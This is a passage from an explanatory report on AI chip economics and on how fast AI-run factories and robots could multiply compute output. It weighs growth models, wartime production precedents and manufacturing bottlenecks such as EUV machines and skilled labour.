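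This calculation depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. The investor Michael Burry has argued that technology companies overstate their profits by assuming that AI chips last too long. The rise in H100 rents is evidence against him, since the chip came out in 2022 and still rented for more in 2026 than a year earlier. But it could lose that value quickly if the shortage ended.

Some of the largest buyers now spend more cash than their businesses generate. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. By October, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Companies with negative free cash flow have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings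 to keep increasing their investment. The $3 trillion in the article's title covers commitments by the same five companies, including leases of up to 30 years and some commitments unrelated to AI.

Smaller datacenter companies buy GPUs with loans backed by customer contracts. An AI developer signs a contract for four or five years, often for 50 to 100 megawatts. Sometimes a large cloud company guarantees the payments, which makes the loan cheaper. This arrangement lets developers use far more hardware than they could buy themselves, but it spreads the losses widely if a developer can't pay.

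So far, developers' revenue has grown very fast. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 12 times as much as a year before, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that it spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its revenue growth had slowed to 47% in the quarter, but even that rate, if it continued for a year, would multiply revenue by 4.7, slightly more than the fourfold yearly growth in its compute spending. In August, Epoch AI concluded from a case study of Anthropic that a lack of financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

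However, Anthropic's plans leave little room for a slowdown. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter and has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That commitment equals 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

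## Whether AI-run factories could expand output faster

All the growth rates so far assume that people design the chips, build the factories and decide how much to invest. Habryka thought advanced AI could change this, and told Cannell that the key question was "how fast AGI could make technological hardware and software progress". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do the mental work people do. If such an AI could also control robots, GPU production would no longer depend on the number of human engineers and construction workers.

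### Better designs and more factories

Forethought describes two feedback loops that run through hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI designs better chips, which run more AI, which designs still better chips. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build more chip factories, whose output runs more AI and more robots. (A third loop, through software, needs no new hardware.)

The chip-technology loop has the shorter delay, because existing factories can make a new design. Designing a chip takes a year or longer today. An advanced wafer then spends about 90 days in the factory, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, from a 2026 series on economic growth after full automation. If AI cut the design work to a month, a new generation could appear about every four months. A new manufacturing process would take longer, because engineers usually need one to two years to get enough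 working chips out of it.

Forethought uses energy efficiency to estimate how far this loop could go. It cites an Epoch AI estimate that current kinds of chips could become about 200 times as efficient, a little over two orders of magnitude. Its upper estimate is based on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which allows at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. An 8-bit operation turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least eight bits, which Forethought rounds up to ten. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's figure of about 10¹³.

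Cannell would call this far too high, since he thinks the brain is already close to the practical limit of energy efficiency. But by his figures, matching a 10-watt brain takes 10 kilowatts of GPUs, so chips could still become a thousand times more efficient.

Energy efficiency now doubles about every 2.7 years, so the first 200-fold gain would take about 20 years. To achieve it in two years, AI would have to double efficiency roughly every three months, which is about how long one wafer spends in the factory.

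The chip-production loop has a longer delay. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a study of 635 chip factories in which the average time from construction to production was 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. McKinsey's *Semiconductors have a big opportunity* puts the time to the start of volume production at 28 to 32 months in East Asia, 40 to 50 in Europe and more than 50 for some American factories.

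Forethought allowed for five orders of magnitude of growth from this loop on Earth, but some of that growth has already happened. The 60 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2026 is almost 2% of the world's electricity, about ten times the share Forethought started from. That leaves closer to four and a half orders of magnitude, which is still ample for a thousandfold increase.

### How fast a self-copying industry grows

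Suppose that factories, robots and power stations can together build a complete copy of themselves in a time T. If all their output goes into further copies, it doubles every T:

**output after time t = starting output × 2^(t ÷ T)**

A thousandfold increase in output takes ten doublings. That is 30 years if output doubles every three years, ten years if it doubles every year, and two and a half years if it doubles every three months.

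This assumes that new capacity starts work at once. In practice, the factories that open today come from the smaller industry that existed when builders paid for them. A simple model in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* includes this delay, and implies that:

**doubling time = T × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

For example, an industry that would double every three months with no delay doubles only once a year with a two-year delay, because its new capacity comes from the industry as it was two years earlier, when it was a quarter of its current size. The table shows how long a thousandfold increase takes.

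| T | No delay | 6-month delay | 15-month delay | 2-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 33 years | 38 years | 42 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 13 years | 17 years | 20 years |
| 3 months | 2.5 years | 5 years | 8 years | 10 years |

The effective delay is about half the construction time, because builders spend the money gradually. The 15-month column therefore corresponds to East Asian chip factories, which take 28 to 32 months to build. With that delay, even very productive robots would need eight years to multiply output by a thousand.

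AI chip output has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, a rate that would give a thousandfold increase in under eight years. An automated industry that doubled every year would grow more slowly, but it could keep growing for longer because it would build its own factories, power stations and workers. The present boom depends on converting phone-chip capacity and spending a growing share of world output, both of which have limits.

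*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimated T from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. Binder added the machines and buildings each industry needs, replaced human workers with robots and computers, and calculated that the whole system could copy itself in about a year, without any new technology beyond the AI and robots.

That is much faster than any real economy grows, because people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment. More factories would also help little without more workers to run them. Robots would remove that limit cheaply. By Binder's figures, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a worker paid $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

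*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, which uses the same kind of tables, gives a doubling time of between nine months and 1.2 years after allowing for construction delays and poorer ores. If people consume part of the output, this rises to between 1.2 and 2.2 years. Part 3 cuts the central estimate to between four and eight months by assuming no offices, cheaper and less durable equipment, and older methods that need more labour but fewer machines. That estimate is shakier, partly because its limits on cheaper equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not measurements.

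Some people expect much faster growth in the long run. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought researchers Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week. One argument, from a comment on *The industrial explosion*, is that fruit flies can double their mass in one to three days. This shows that physics allows fast self-copying, but fruit flies don't make anything like an advanced processor, and nobody has a design for a machine that can both copy itself quickly and make advanced processors.

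The first doubling would also be slow, because today's economy makes a lot of consumer goods and too few of the machines that build other machines. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2* calculates that energy output would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again. If it then doubled every year, a thousandfold increase would take about 14 years in total. Chip output could grow a thousandfold sooner by taking a larger share of the economy's electricity and materials. If that share rose tenfold, the economy would have to grow only a hundredfold, which would take about 11 years.

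### Earlier industrial expansions

Factories have sometimes expanded about this fast without AI. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compares yearly growth before and after sudden jumps in demand. The last column shows how long a tenfold increase would take at the faster rate, and the last row adds Nvidia for comparison.

| Product | Growth per year before | Growth per year after | Time for tenfold |
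|---|---|---|---|
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | none | 4.65-fold | 1.5 years |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.5 years |
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 years |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 3.6 years |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | none | 1.7-fold | 4.3 years |
| Small piloted drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 8.3 years |
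| Nvidia processor dies, 2022 to 2025 | – | 2.1-fold | 3.1 years |

Nvidia's output of silicon has therefore already grown at a wartime pace, at a rate between those of Soviet tank and American fighter production. The causes are similar too, since American car makers converted their factories to make military vehicles, much as TSMC moved capacity from phone chips to AI chips. Synthetic rubber is the better precedent for building an industry from almost nothing. Its production grew very fast, but that still took four years, even with government money and wartime urgency. None of these wartime products required anything as hard to make as an EUV machine.

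### Objections from the factory floor

The most detailed case against a speed-up is *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI models for a Samsung chip factory in the US. It supposes that AI could do all office work at ten times human speed and that capable humanoid robots existed. The engineer estimates that the capacity to make advanced chips would then grow 17% to 18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%. At those rates, capacity would double in a little over four years instead of five.

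Problems with yield, the share of chips that work, can slow expansion. A wafer goes through thousands of steps, and a change at step 50 may cause a defect at step 350. Some faults appear only when the factory runs at full volume. AI can analyse each batch faster, but it still has to wait months for the next one. It could test many variations in parallel and learn more from each. Yield problems slow new processes more than they slow additional factories for an old one, because an extra factory could copy a process that already works.

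EUV machines are a harder problem. ASML takes four to five months to assemble each one, or seven to nine including installation, and its suppliers have their own slow steps. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, one reader suspected that advanced chips would be the main bottleneck for the whole automated economy. The author replied that chips are a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, so the economy could make up for long lead times by starting more projects at once. But the author conceded that the industry tables could hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger sector.

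Faster growth depends on whether robots could expand ASML's suppliers as well as the chip factories. If ASML kept making 100 machines a year, the number in use would take more than 60 years to grow tenfold from roughly 700 in 2030. If ASML and its suppliers could double their output every year after 2030, it would take about five years. The Samsung engineer would change their mind if AI helped ASML go from about 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which is far more than ASML currently plans.

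Some steps can't be hurried much. Concrete often needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment must run for weeks or months before certain faults appear. But these waits add up to months, while building a chip factory takes years. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. A chip factory is far more complex, so 168 days is probably close to the best robots could do. With construction times near a year, the effective delay would be about six months, and output could still grow a thousandfold in five years if T is three months, according to the table above.

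Investors could also slow the expansion. In *GATE*, the extra cost of rapid compute expansion rises with the fourth power of its speed, compared with the square for ordinary equipment, so doubling the speed raises that cost 16-fold instead of fourfold. The exponent is an assumption rather than a measurement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that investors would provide the money, because even a $100,000 robot could return 200% a year. ASML's suppliers have been cautious during the present boom, which gives some reason to doubt this.

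Binder expects regulators to slow an automated industry but not stop it, because investors could build one almost anywhere and any country that refused would fall behind. This argument is less convincing for advanced chips, whose production depends so heavily on ASML and TSMC that a few governments could hold back the whole supply.

Finally, AI needs people to build the robots that would replace them. Davidson and MacAskill answer that AI would first direct human workers, and self-copying factories would come later. Chip factories need fairly few people to expand. The Samsung engineer cites a McKinsey estimate that the US could be short of 90,000 skilled technicians, and says that people can train for these jobs in eight weeks to two years. A robot that works day and night covers the hours of about four people, so roughly 20,000 sufficiently skilled robots could fill the gap. Manufacturers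 made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so the robots' skill is a bigger obstacle than their number.

Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, in *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, consider shortages of skilled people the main constraint on expanding production. They think chip factories are unlikely to provide more than 10³⁶ FLOP of cumulative compute by 2034. That limit is extremely high, about two million times the 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP that the world's entire stock of AI chips in January 2026 could do in a year at full speed.

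### Models with weak links

Some economists expect even very capable AI to raise growth only gradually. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) treats production as a chain of tasks in which the weakest link limits output. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers, so automating a task speeds it up, but total output still depends on the tasks that people do. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) concludes that growth accelerates only after AI has automated the vast majority of the weak links.

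Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a critical blog post, reports that growth reaches 13% a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario of Jones and Tonetti's model. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30%, mainly because he or she thinks automation will come sooner. The economy doubles in just under six years at 13% growth and in under three at 30%. Both are much slower than Binder's doubling time of one year, although Binder counts physical output and assumes that full automation has already happened.

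*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a stricter version of the argument. It defines a bottleneck as a task that must grow without limit or become ever more valuable for total output to grow without limit. If at least one essential physical task can't be automated, then human labour remains necessary even with unlimited computing power. The conclusion follows from the definition, but the paper assumes that such tasks exist and doesn't identify one in chip manufacturing.

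Binder replies that a few remaining human tasks limit output less than they seem to, because everyone who loses other work can move to them. If people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold, or 1.3 orders of magnitude, before it runs out of workers. By the same reasoning, a thousandfold increase across the whole economy would require automating all but one task in a thousand. Chip production alone could grow further, because it employs a small part of the workforce and could draw workers from the rest of the economy. Those workers would still need training, and very few people have the skill to polish mirrors for EUV machines.

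### AI in chip design, factories and robotics

AI already helps with chip design. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaEvolve system had simplified an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU. Larger savings in design time seem likely, because engineers describe circuits in code and Binder reports that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. Faster design mostly affects the chip-technology loop, because it gets more computing out of each wafer without increasing the number of wafers.

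In factories, AI mainly looks for defects. The Samsung engineer works on image-recognition and language models that help prevent the loss of large numbers of wafers. Better yield is valuable, but it can't raise output any further once every die works. If 60% of processor dies work now, as Epoch AI assumes, perfect yield would raise output by two-thirds, or about 0.2 orders of magnitude. Robots also have little routine labour left to take over, because the most advanced factories are already fully automated except for maintenance and repair, which still need people. Karsten and Koslosky (2026) stress in *Strengthening the U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Workforce* that chip factories can't run at scale without a steady supply of specially trained workers.

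Robots are much further from doing that work. Binder describes systems that fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, while Denain and Rivière say that most humanoids sold today can't do much useful work and are used for research or marketing. A repair robot in a chip factory would have to be extremely reliable, because fitting the wrong seal in a machine could cause enormous losses. The Samsung engineer expects that any factory would test one for at least months before trusting it.

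If robots became capable, their production could grow quickly. Humanoid output has doubled every six months, though from a tiny base. The tightest constraint is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's speed into force at each joint. Current supply would allow about 500,000 humanoids a year. If demand surges at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume people still run the factories, so robots that helped build other robots could raise those numbers.

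Even on that schedule, large numbers of robots would arrive only around 2030, and a chip factory they began building then would open a year or more later. So far, AI has sped up chip design and raised yield. It hasn't shortened factory construction or the months ASML needs to assemble an EUV machine, the steps that most limit how fast production can grow.
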